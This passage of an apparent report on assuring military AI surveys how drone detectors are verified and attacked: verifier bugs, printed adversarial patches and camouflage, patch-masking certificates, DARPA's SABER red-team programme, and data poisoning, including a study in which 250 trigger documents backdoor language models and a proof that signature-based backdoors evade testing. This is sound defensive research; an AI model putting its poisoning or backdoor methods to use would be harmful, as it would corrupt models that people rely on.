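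The results of an entry called SuperSimple show that finding a counterexample for a weak network is fairly easy, and that most of the effort goes into proving that a strong network is safe. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that lowers the margin, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

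The overall score hides large differences between tasks:

| What the network does | Input | Changes to cover | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 400 to 800 sensor values | Mostly 5 to 40% in a few values | All 62 questions settled |
| Recognises indoor objects | 32 × 56 colour image | Camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm | 93 of 100 proved, 6 disproved |
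| Detects objects | 52 × 52 colour image | Limited changes to the pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Recognises traffic signs | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 colour image | Limited changes to the pixels | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |
| Classifies photographs | 224 × 224 colour image | Changes to anything from one pixel to all | All 18 proved |

The photograph classifier has 138 million weights, so size alone does not rule out verification. The number of units that the permitted changes make unstable matters more, and it rises with ε. In the test with indoor objects, a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre was enough to make a worthwhile verification problem, and a drone's camera shakes much more than that.

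The object detector is the closest of these to the one on the reconnaissance drone. Its designers started from the YOLOv2 detector and replaced the main part with a much smaller network. The requirement is that at least one box still carries the right label with enough confidence, which allows the detector to add false boxes elsewhere in the picture. A detector that works on images of 640 by 640 pixels receives about 150 times as much data as this one.

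Networks that steer or predict from a few measurements are much easier to verify. The tools proved or disproved every property they were given for a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway, and two of them did the same for the stability of a simulated quadcopter under a neural controller. An air force that wants proofs about learned components should probably begin with networks of this kind.

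For image classifiers, robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks for the contest with a method that rewards tight bounds as well as correct answers, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200.

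| Test images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

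Classifiers trained without regard to proofs get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right. To obtain guarantees against changes of eight levels, about 3% of the brightness range, the designer has to accept a network that misclassifies 43% of images even without an attack, an error rate few commanders would accept in a detector. The undecided images also make the networks harder to compare. For changes of two levels (2/255), the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all its undecided images turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.6%, which is higher than the standard network could reach even if all of its own were robust.

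Small changes to every pixel are also an artificial threat, as the *Science of Safe AI* workshop conceded. An attacker who can adjust every pixel between the camera and the detector can usually replace the whole image, and defences against printed patches need a different form of certificate. Certifying a network against corrupted training data is a separate problem. The small-change guarantee still rules out the classic laboratory attack, and it is probably some evidence that the network does not depend on invisible details.

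### Verifiers that give wrong answers

When a verifier wrongly answers "not robust", anyone can expose the mistake by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A wrong "robust" answer is harder to catch because it comes with no counterexample to test. Most verifiers also do not produce a proof that an independent program could check step by step, as Isabelle checked the proof for seL4. The trusted computing base therefore includes the whole verifier, the graphics libraries and, for several tools, a commercial optimisation package.

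The contest gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, but eight of the 13 tools in 2026 still gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate had 955 wrong answers, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so only some of the wrong answers are false proofs.

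Usually the organisers do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that answered "not robust" has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof goes unnoticed. One 2026 result is therefore hard to interpret. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the winner proved 123. This may be a real advance, but the test's designers warn that it may not expose tools that give false proofs, because they had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

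The α,β-CROWN team designed a test called SoundnessBench for this problem. It contains networks with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the test's 60 questions, and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer of the contest.

Troxell and colleagues built networks that are mathematically guaranteed to be robust, however hard that is to verify. In one design, a pair of ReLU units receives γ + t and γ − t, where γ is a positive constant and t depends on the image. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so at least one is positive and its unit is active. A verifier that bounds the two units separately has to allow for the impossible case in which both output zero.

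Several of the five verifiers the researchers tested wrongly reported that robust networks were not robust, mainly because of numerical tolerances. Some of these errors appeared when the researchers set ε to 99.9% of the exact limit. For the worked example at (1.0, 0.5), ε would then be 0.124875 and the lowest y would be 0.0005. A verifier that treats anything below 0.001 as zero would report a counterexample that does not exist. In separate tests on networks known to be vulnerable, the researchers found a more dangerous bug that made a popular verifier report them as robust. The bug affected requirements with alternatives joined by "or". Counterexamples in classification often have this form because any of the other classes may get the highest score. The developers have since fixed the bug.

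The contest's rules had a similar weakness. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026 the input has to lie strictly within the limits. In the longer term, the organisers want to require a checkable proof with every "robust" answer, so that a small checker could replace the verifier in the trusted computing base. This is probably the most valuable improvement a military buyer could ask for.

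### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even a correct proof may describe slightly different arithmetic from the drone's. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a simple example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

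SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In real arithmetic, the function never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A correct proof in real arithmetic that the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 0, because the computer rounds 10⁸ + 1 to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from the workstation that ran the verifier. According to Manino and colleagues, such differences are large enough to invalidate many of the network verifiers' safety proofs, and an attacker who understands the arithmetic can exploit these differences.

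One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs, using tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. Most could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete even with real numbers, and these tools also have to track every rounding step.

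In the meantime, engineers can leave room for rounding errors by proving a stricter result than they need, such as that y is above 0.001 rather than above 0. Someone still has to work out how large those errors can become on the drone's own processor. The verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds, but its developers promise this only when it runs on an ordinary processor, and large networks need graphics processors to be practical.

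To save memory and power on small drones, engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits than it had in training, and a proof about the original weights does not cover the compressed ones. Tumlin and colleagues' tool can prove that a network's answer stays the same for every set of weights within a range. They let the weights in one layer of a digit classifier vary by 0.2% of that layer's range of weights, roughly the rounding error of 8-bit storage, and certified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The tool does not yet model the whole-number arithmetic that many compressed networks use. Its ranges are also far too narrow to cover deliberate damage, such as the flipped bit that multiplied a weight by 65,536.

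## Patches, camouflage and decoys on the battlefield

Robustness certificates cover small changes to every pixel, but an enemy on the ground can rarely make such changes because the pixels exist only inside the drone. The enemy can instead paint a vehicle, lay a printed patch on its roof, build a decoy or wait for fog. A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, and fog changes nearly all of them, so both far exceed the few brightness levels of change that verifiers can handle. How much this matters depends on how well these methods work against a real airborne camera, and on whether researchers can extend the proofs to cover them.

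### Printed patches seen from above

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative public test. The researchers attacked YOLOv3, a widely used object detector that they had retrained to find cars in overhead images. For each box it draws, the detector gives an objectness score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the box contains an object. The researchers knew every detail of the network, so they could have a computer adjust a coloured pattern until the scores of patched cars in stored photographs fell. They then printed the patterns on paper. One design was a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres for the car's roof, and the other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, for the ground around the car.

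They filmed three of their own cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how much each car's average score fell compared with film of the same car without a patch.

| Car | Conditions | Roof patch, from 40 m | Ground strips, from 40 m | Roof patch, from 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Parked in sun | 75% | 57% | 49% |
| Grey | Parked in shade | 75% | Not tested | Not tested |
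| Grey | Moving | 66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| White | Parked in sun | 72% | 25% | 25% |
| White | Parked in shade | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
| White | Moving | 71% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Blue | Parked in shade | Not tested | Not tested | 79% |

If the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything that scores at least 0.5, a 72% fall lowers the car's score to about 0.25 and the detector misses it. A 25% fall lowers the score to about 0.68, so the detector still finds the car. On these averages, the roof patch would have hidden the white car from the building but not from the drone. Shade made the patch more effective on the white car but made no difference on the grey one. The effect of distance is hard to isolate because the drone filmed in a different place and at a different angle, and the researchers had designed a separate patch for each place.

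These results are also the best published evidence that such attacks weaken outside the laboratory, because the researchers had first tested the same designs digitally by pasting them into stored images. In that test, the roof patch lowered scores by 71% in the street and 88% in the car park, so the car park's patch should have been the stronger one. On the two real cars parked there in the sun, it lowered scores by only 49% and 25%. The ground strips had also beaten the roof patch digitally, lowering scores by 81%, but did worse on real cars. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found the same digital ranking. They suggest that strips are sensitive to small errors in placement, scale and viewing angle, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

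Part of the effect may not depend on the optimised pattern. When Du and colleagues pasted random patterns into images, scores still fell by 22 to 51%. They did not print any random patterns, so nobody knows how much of the fall on the real cars came from simply covering the roof. It could be a lot, judging by Woo and Lee's results. Their detector's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cars and false alarms, was 56% on unpatched images, 20% with a random sheet on the roofs and 6% with the optimised one. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but for roof patches the random sheet accounts for about 70% of it. An enemy who knows nothing about the network might therefore make a detector like this one much less accurate with a painted board. Simulated weather alone reduced the score from 56% to 34%.

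Du and colleagues analysed 7,351 frames of film in total, which is about five minutes at 25 frames a second. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the footage is evidence about three cars in two places, and much weaker than thousands of separate encounters would be. The researchers mention the cost of such experiments and the need for permission to fly.

A military drone would normally see a patch from many distances and angles. If each pixel covers one centimetre of ground at 60 metres, the roof sheet fills about 119 by 84 pixels. At 600 metres, the same camera records it in about 12 by 8 pixels, roughly a hundredth as many, which blurs away most of the pattern. The car shrinks too, so the detector may well miss it even without a patch. A patch also has to suit the detector. Du and colleagues note that patches made for YOLOv2 do not transfer well to YOLOv3, the next version of the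 same detector. An enemy who has recovered a drone with a working detector can avoid this problem by making the patch for that detector.

### Camouflage for machines

An attacker can also cover the whole vehicle with camouflage. Most published tests of this take place in conditions very unlike a battlefield. The physical test in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) used a 1:24 scale model of an Audi Q5, about 20 centimetres long, which the researchers photographed with a phone at three distances in three settings. The camouflage lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN, a detector that had resisted the rival designs, to 0.529, where 1 is perfect.

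*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that unrestricted patterns were highly effective in synthetic aerial images, but patterns that someone could realistically apply to a vehicle were less so. Changing the vehicle's shape as well as its texture recovered most of the lost effectiveness. *CBA* (2023) alters the vehicle's surroundings instead of the vehicle.

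Soldiers have to hide from people as well as software, and a conspicuous printed pattern may reveal them. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted 24 patches onto vehicles in drone photographs. The detector's F1 score, another measure that combines misses and false alarms, fell from 0.55 to 0.38. Van Etten then trained a second network to detect the patches. It scored 0.68, so the patches were on average 24% easier to find than the unpatched vehicles. A force that runs both networks could treat every patch it detects as a sign that someone is trying to hide something there.

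The second network, however, almost entirely missed two black and white patches, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12, probably because they looked too unlike the ten patches in its training set. One of them was the most effective of all the patches at hiding vehicles. Van Etten asks how large a library of patches a defender would need, and nobody has a good answer. *VFACamou* (2026), a design for clothing that hides people from drones, aims to deceive human observers as well as networks as the drone's distance and angle change. If designers succeed at that, searching for odd-looking patterns will be less useful.

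### Why a robust detector accepts a good decoy

Decoys most clearly show the limits of a proof about images. Let x be a photograph of a real tank, and suppose a verifier has proved that the detector labels every image within ε of x as a tank. If an inflatable tank produces an image within ε of x, the proof guarantees that the detector will label the decoy as a tank too.

The mathematics is correct, but "a tank" has no mathematical definition. Whether an object is a tank depends on features such as its armour, engine and gun, and a photograph records only the light that reached the camera. Engineers can therefore only choose which changes to an image should leave the label the same, such as brightness changes up to some limit, any pattern within a small square, or fog up to a certain density. Someone still has to judge whether every image the proof covers shows the same kind of object.

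Deciding what a detector should output can be difficult even without an enemy. In thick enough fog, nobody can see the tank, so the right output is no detection. No detector could meet a requirement to find the tank in any fog, so engineers have to choose the density beyond which the requirement no longer applies. They also have to choose how much of the tank a patch can cover before the requirement no longer applies.

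A second sensor can help by measuring a different property of the object. A thermal camera can distinguish a cold inflatable decoy from a tank with a warm engine, so engineers could require both cameras to agree before the drone reports a tank. The enemy may then put a heater in the decoy. This makes decoys more expensive and slower to produce, which helps the army facing them, but the specification still describes only images.

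### Covering the patch with masks

Against patches of limited size, verification researchers have a much better defence than proofs about small changes. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal presented in 2022, makes many copies of an image, covers a different area of each with a blank square mask, and compares the labels that a classifier gives them. The masks overlap enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is, so the label for that copy cannot depend on the patch.

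For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of up to 32 by 32, or about 2% of the image, masks of 64 by 64 pixels in six positions across and six down are enough to cover the patch wherever it is. The program makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all 36 get the same label, the program returns it. If they disagree, the program takes each copy whose label differs from the majority's and adds each of the 36 masks to it in turn. It returns a minority label only if a copy keeps that label under all 36 added masks. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

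To certify an image, the engineers check that the classifier labels the unpatched image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. That takes 36 + 630 = 666 tests. If the image passes them all, no patch of that size can change the program's answer, for the following reasons:

- One copy has the patch completely hidden, so it gets the right label. If all the copies agree, they agree on that one.
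- If a minority copy has a wrong label, one of the second masks hides the patch. The copy then gets the right label, so the wrong one does not survive.
- If the majority is wrong, the copy with the hidden patch is in the minority. Whatever second mask the program adds, the result is the unpatched image under two masks, which always gets the right label. That label survives, and the program returns it.

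On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser reports a certified accuracy of 62.1% for patches that cover 2% of the image, and an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%. The proof holds for any pattern inside the patch. It also treats the network as a black box, so it avoids the search through active and inactive units that makes other verification slow.

Some newer methods raise an alarm when an image may contain a harmful patch but do not try to recover the right label. They need only one mask on each copy of the image. If a patch causes a wrong label, the copy whose mask hides the patch will get a different label, which triggers the alarm. Earlier versions could not certify an image if the classifier got it wrong to begin with or if its masked copies received different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and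 colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to some of these images. *MRCert* (2026) is meant to certify images received after deployment, such as a drone's, which may already contain a patch. Alarms suit a drone with an operator better than one without, and an enemy could scatter cheap patches to trigger many of them.

Object detection is harder, because a picture may contain many objects and the detector must also locate them. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) provides a certificate about which kinds of object are present, but not where they are. It turns a picture with several labels into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a lorry?" and "Is there a person?", and protects each answer with PatchCleanser. ObjectSeeker, a 2022 method from largely the same group as PatchCleanser, works with the boxes that a detector draws around objects. It can certify that a patch will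 not make an object vanish from the detector's output, but the patch may still add false objects.

Masking works poorly when the object is small. Seen from above, a car is about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. To cover the 1.19-metre roof sheet with the same arrangement of masks, each mask has to be about 2.4 metres wide, and two of them side by side can hide the whole car. The classifier would then have to recognise a completely hidden car, so certification is effectively impossible. Smaller masks in more positions would leave more of the car visible, but the number of pairs to test rises with the square of the number of masks.

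The guarantee also assumes a single patch, so it doesn't cover the three ground strips or a column of vehicles with a patch on every roof. If a vehicle is painted all over, any mask that hides the paint also hides the vehicle. The best certificates therefore cover a printed patch on an object that fills much of the picture, which is closer to the view from a guided munition on its final approach than to a reconnaissance drone's wide view.

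### Proofs about brightness, rotation and fog

Proofs can also cover natural changes to a scene if someone can describe them with a few numbers. Brightness is the simplest case, since a brighter or darker image is roughly the original with the same amount b added to every pixel. In the two-input network from the discussion of verifiers, the output at (1.0, 0.5) becomes

y = (1.5 + 2b) − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 + 2b.

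The answer stays right until the scene darkens by 0.25, whereas the limit was 0.125 when an attacker could change the two inputs independently. Because all the pixels have to change together, the set of possible images is much smaller, and a verifier can cover larger changes. Rotation also has only one unknown, the angle, but each pixel's value depends on it in a complicated way. Verifiers usually split the range of angles into short intervals and bound every pixel's value over each interval.

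There is no comparable formula for fog. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes a method that learns one from examples. Researchers train a second network, G, to turn a clear image x and a few control numbers z into an image of the same scene under different conditions. They then join it to the classifier and ask a verifier to prove that

classifier(G(x, z)) = the correct label, for every z within a stated range.

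The verifier can treat the two networks as one. The second often uses smooth S-shaped functions instead of ReLU units, so the verifier bounds each function between straight lines and tightens the lines wherever they produce a false counterexample.

This is probably the best available way to express a phrase like "moderate fog" in a specification. But the proof only covers fog as G generates it, and G was trained on a limited set of pictures. If smoke from a burning vehicle scatters light differently from anything in that set, the proof does not cover it. Robey's experiments with the method used handwritten digits and the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, which are very different from drone footage. The enemy can also influence the conditions, since armies make smoke on purpose.

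### SABER and the testers' answer

Some supporters of formal verification accept that this part of the problem needs other methods. In *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) urge the US Army to use formal methods widely, but call them "not a silver bullet". They warn that large neural networks give adversaries new ways to corrupt data feeds, and list DARPA's red-team project SABER among the programmes that could help.

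DARPA had already funded research on defences through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which began around 2020 and supported new defences against adversarial inputs and public tools for testing them. SABER starts from doubts about whether the attacks would work on a battlefield. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have typically tested them in simulations or in physical settings with "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations gave the researchers complete control of the data and access to the model's internals, so the results may not carry over to real operations. The experiments with printed patches support this concern.

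*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan to combine four kinds of attack that researchers usually study separately: physical objects, adversarial inputs, computer break-ins and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the SABER programme, told SIGNAL Media that work on AI security had been "overly focused on the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

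SABER has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across country. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise contains four experiments, and the team's effectiveness R should rise by 40% between the first and the last:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose P has a weight of 0.5, and T and C have weights of 0.25 each. If an attack leaves the vehicle at 80% of its normal speed and T and C are both 1, R is 1 / 0.9, or 1.11. If a later attack leaves it at 50% and T and C have both fallen to 0.8, R is 1 / 0.65, or 1.54, an increase of 38%. An attack that works perfectly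 but takes weeks to prepare may therefore score lower than a cruder one, which is sensible in war.

The rules also address the dispute about how much a real attacker knows. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will work with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last presumably without being able to query the model. Each experiment lasts at least seven days, and the team must consider several sensors at once, such as a drone's ordinary and thermal cameras. If attacks succeed with full access and fail without it, DARPA will have the first public-sector measurement of how much a captured drone helps an enemy.

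BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026, and Lockheed Martin won a $4.7 million contract later that month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The programme lasts 24 months, so it will probably run until early 2028, and some of the vehicles may be in service before the tests end.

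DARPA had published no results by early December 2026, and it may never publish many, because participants in the exercises need clearance for secret information and the agency must approve any publication. This secrecy is a drawback compared with proofs, which any outsider with the network and the specification can check. The programme also does not cover improving the vehicles, although the red team will tell their developers what it found.

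### Certificates and field trials

Even a complete set of SABER results would leave gaps that a certificate can fill. If a red team tries ten patches and the drone finds the vehicle every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). That figure applies only to patches like those ten. A patch certificate covers every pattern that fits inside the stated square, but only on the images the engineers certified.

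A field trial can reveal effects that nobody thought to specify, such as glare on a wet lens or a decoy that fools the operator as well as the detector. It can also test whether the drone completes its mission, which it may do even if the detector misses a vehicle in half the frames. Trials can also help decide which attacks are worth certifying against. If the red team does as well with tarpaulins as with optimised patches, certifying the detector against small patches is a poor use of an army's money.

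## Poisoned training data and altered models

Patch certificates and field trials both assume that a detector's owners trained it on sound data and that the drone carries the model they trained. An enemy can make either assumption false. To poison the data, an enemy only has to put material where the owners will collect it. Poisoned data can also create a backdoor, but a company that trains the model for the army can hide one far better. Replacing or editing the finished model file requires no influence over training, only access to an update server, a delivery or a memory card. Formal proofs protect much better against a swapped file than against bad data.

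### Data corruption as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI that analyses large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They note that the United States used its Maven system for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar tools, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases.

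INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, calls data poisoning a major strategic vulnerability and contrasts it with propaganda, which works only if people see it. An analyst who uses a poisoned model may see only a search result or recommendation that depends on the manipulated material. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, considers how the United States might secretly use poisoning against its adversaries and warns that the country must expect the same in return.

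Maven draws on satellites, data brokers, the military's own drones and sensors, and social media, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. An enemy can post on social media at almost no cost, might sell to a data broker through a front company, and can stage what a satellite photographs. Any of this may later become training data.

The National Academies committee on Air Force testing was particularly worried about poisoning that leaves the labels correct. An enemy could, for example, put the same orange panel on the roof of every lorry it parks in view of the drones. The people labelling the images would correctly write "lorry", so checking the labels would reveal no mistake, but the detector may learn that an orange panel means a lorry. It may then label a missile launcher with such a panel as a lorry too.

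### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To control 0.1% of those tokens, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents in the training data,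 models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Spot checks are very unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set contains 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would then have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

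The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They taught Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples determined how well the attack worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

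But any user would notice gibberish. A plausible summary that leaves out one unit would be more dangerous to a commander, and the experiment doesn't show how many poisoned documents it would take to produce one. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. The models were also small by current standards, and none was an object detector. The experiment is good evidence that a large training set does not dilute the effect of poisoned documents, but weaker evidence that an enemy could secretly control a military model.

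### Many models and a vote

The main provable defence limits the influence of any one training sample. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new image. A hash of each sample determines its slice, so adding one sample never moves the others. Training must also be exactly repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that a slice without any poison always produces the same model.

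Suppose 50 models vote on an image, and 34 answer "tank" while 16 answer "lorry". An inserted sample lands in one slice and can affect only the model trained on it. In the worst case that model switches from "tank" to "lorry". Eight insertions can therefore reduce the vote to 26 against 24 at most, and "tank" still wins. A ninth could produce a tie at 25 each. In general, the answer is certain to survive

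⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here the result is eight or nine, depending on the tie rule. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one slice and may add the new one to another. The same vote therefore certifies the answer against only four altered images.

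The argument doesn't depend on what the poison looks like or how the networks work internally. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors planted through data, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. If those models would vote 34 to 16 for "tank" on a photograph of a tank with an orange panel, eight poisoned samples cannot turn that panel into a working trigger.

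The price is accuracy, because each model learns from a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs:

| Images | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Insertions or deletions that at least half the test images can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
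| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models can raise the limit in principle, but here the extra slices made each model so weak that the certificates shrank. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, as a bribed annotator might, because every model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels. With 400 models, the classifications of half the traffic signs could withstand 176 changed labels, and ordinary accuracy was 95.8%.

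Voting may be hard to improve on. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean samples to be accurate, the number of poisoned samples it can tolerate in a training set of N is at most proportional to N/n. If that is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to tolerate more poison is to find models that learn from fewer examples. Researchers can still prove that voting tolerates somewhat more poison than current guarantees show. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each voter can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote, though the method is exact only for very wide networks.

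A verifier could in theory analyse the training process directly. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the possible changes to the data, every step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. A solver then finds the worst attack that the stated limits allow, so the answer is exact. They have done this only for small linear models, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of samples. The problem is harder than verifying a finished network, which is already difficult, because each weight varies with the attacker's changes to the data instead of being a constant.

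For language models, a guarantee that no word will change is often stricter than necessary. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore also certifies that an attacker cannot produce one particular harmful output. If 34 models choose "hold" as the next word, 16 choose "wait" and none choose "fire", the attacker needs nine poisoned samples to make "wait" tie with "hold", but 17 to make "fire" tie for first place. In practical tests, splitting the training data among models and having them vote also cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But every model has to run for every word, which would be slow on a server and probably impossible on a small drone.

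### When the enemy controls the source

All these certificates are stated in numbers of samples, and an enemy who controls a source of data can supply as many samples as they like. At 25 frames a second, eight images are about a third of a second of video. A decoy that stands in a field for one afternoon can appear in thousands of frames.

Suppose an army trains its 50 models on 50,000 images, and one supplier provides 5% of them. The hash function spreads the supplier's 2,500 images across all the slices, about 50 in each. If the supplier is corrupt, all 50 models have learned from bad data, and a certificate against eight insertions gives no protection.

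Engineers could assign images to slices by source instead of by hash. A corrupt supplier would then control only one vote however many images it sent, and a vote of 34 to 16 would withstand eight corrupt suppliers. This guarantee is more useful to an army, but it requires 50 sources, each with enough data to train a decent model, and few armies have that many. The army would also need reliable records of where each image came from, or a single enemy could pose as 20 suppliers. Even honest sources aren't independent if they all film the same stretch of front, because they would all record any decoys or painted lorries the enemy put there.

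### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A supplier that trains the whole model has even more power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof has two versions, which rest on different assumptions.

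One version works on any model but hides the backdoor only from testers who send inputs and look at outputs. The supplier builds in a check for a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given piece of data but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. If barely visible details of an input, such as the lowest bits of certain pixels, form a valid signature on the rest of it, the model gives the output the supplier wants. Without the private key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the model differs from the same model without the backdoor. This assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most of the internet already relies on. The backdoor would probably not work through a drone's camera, because sensor noise would scramble the lowest bits. An image file or a report that reaches a headquarters computer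 unaltered is a more realistic way to deliver the signature.

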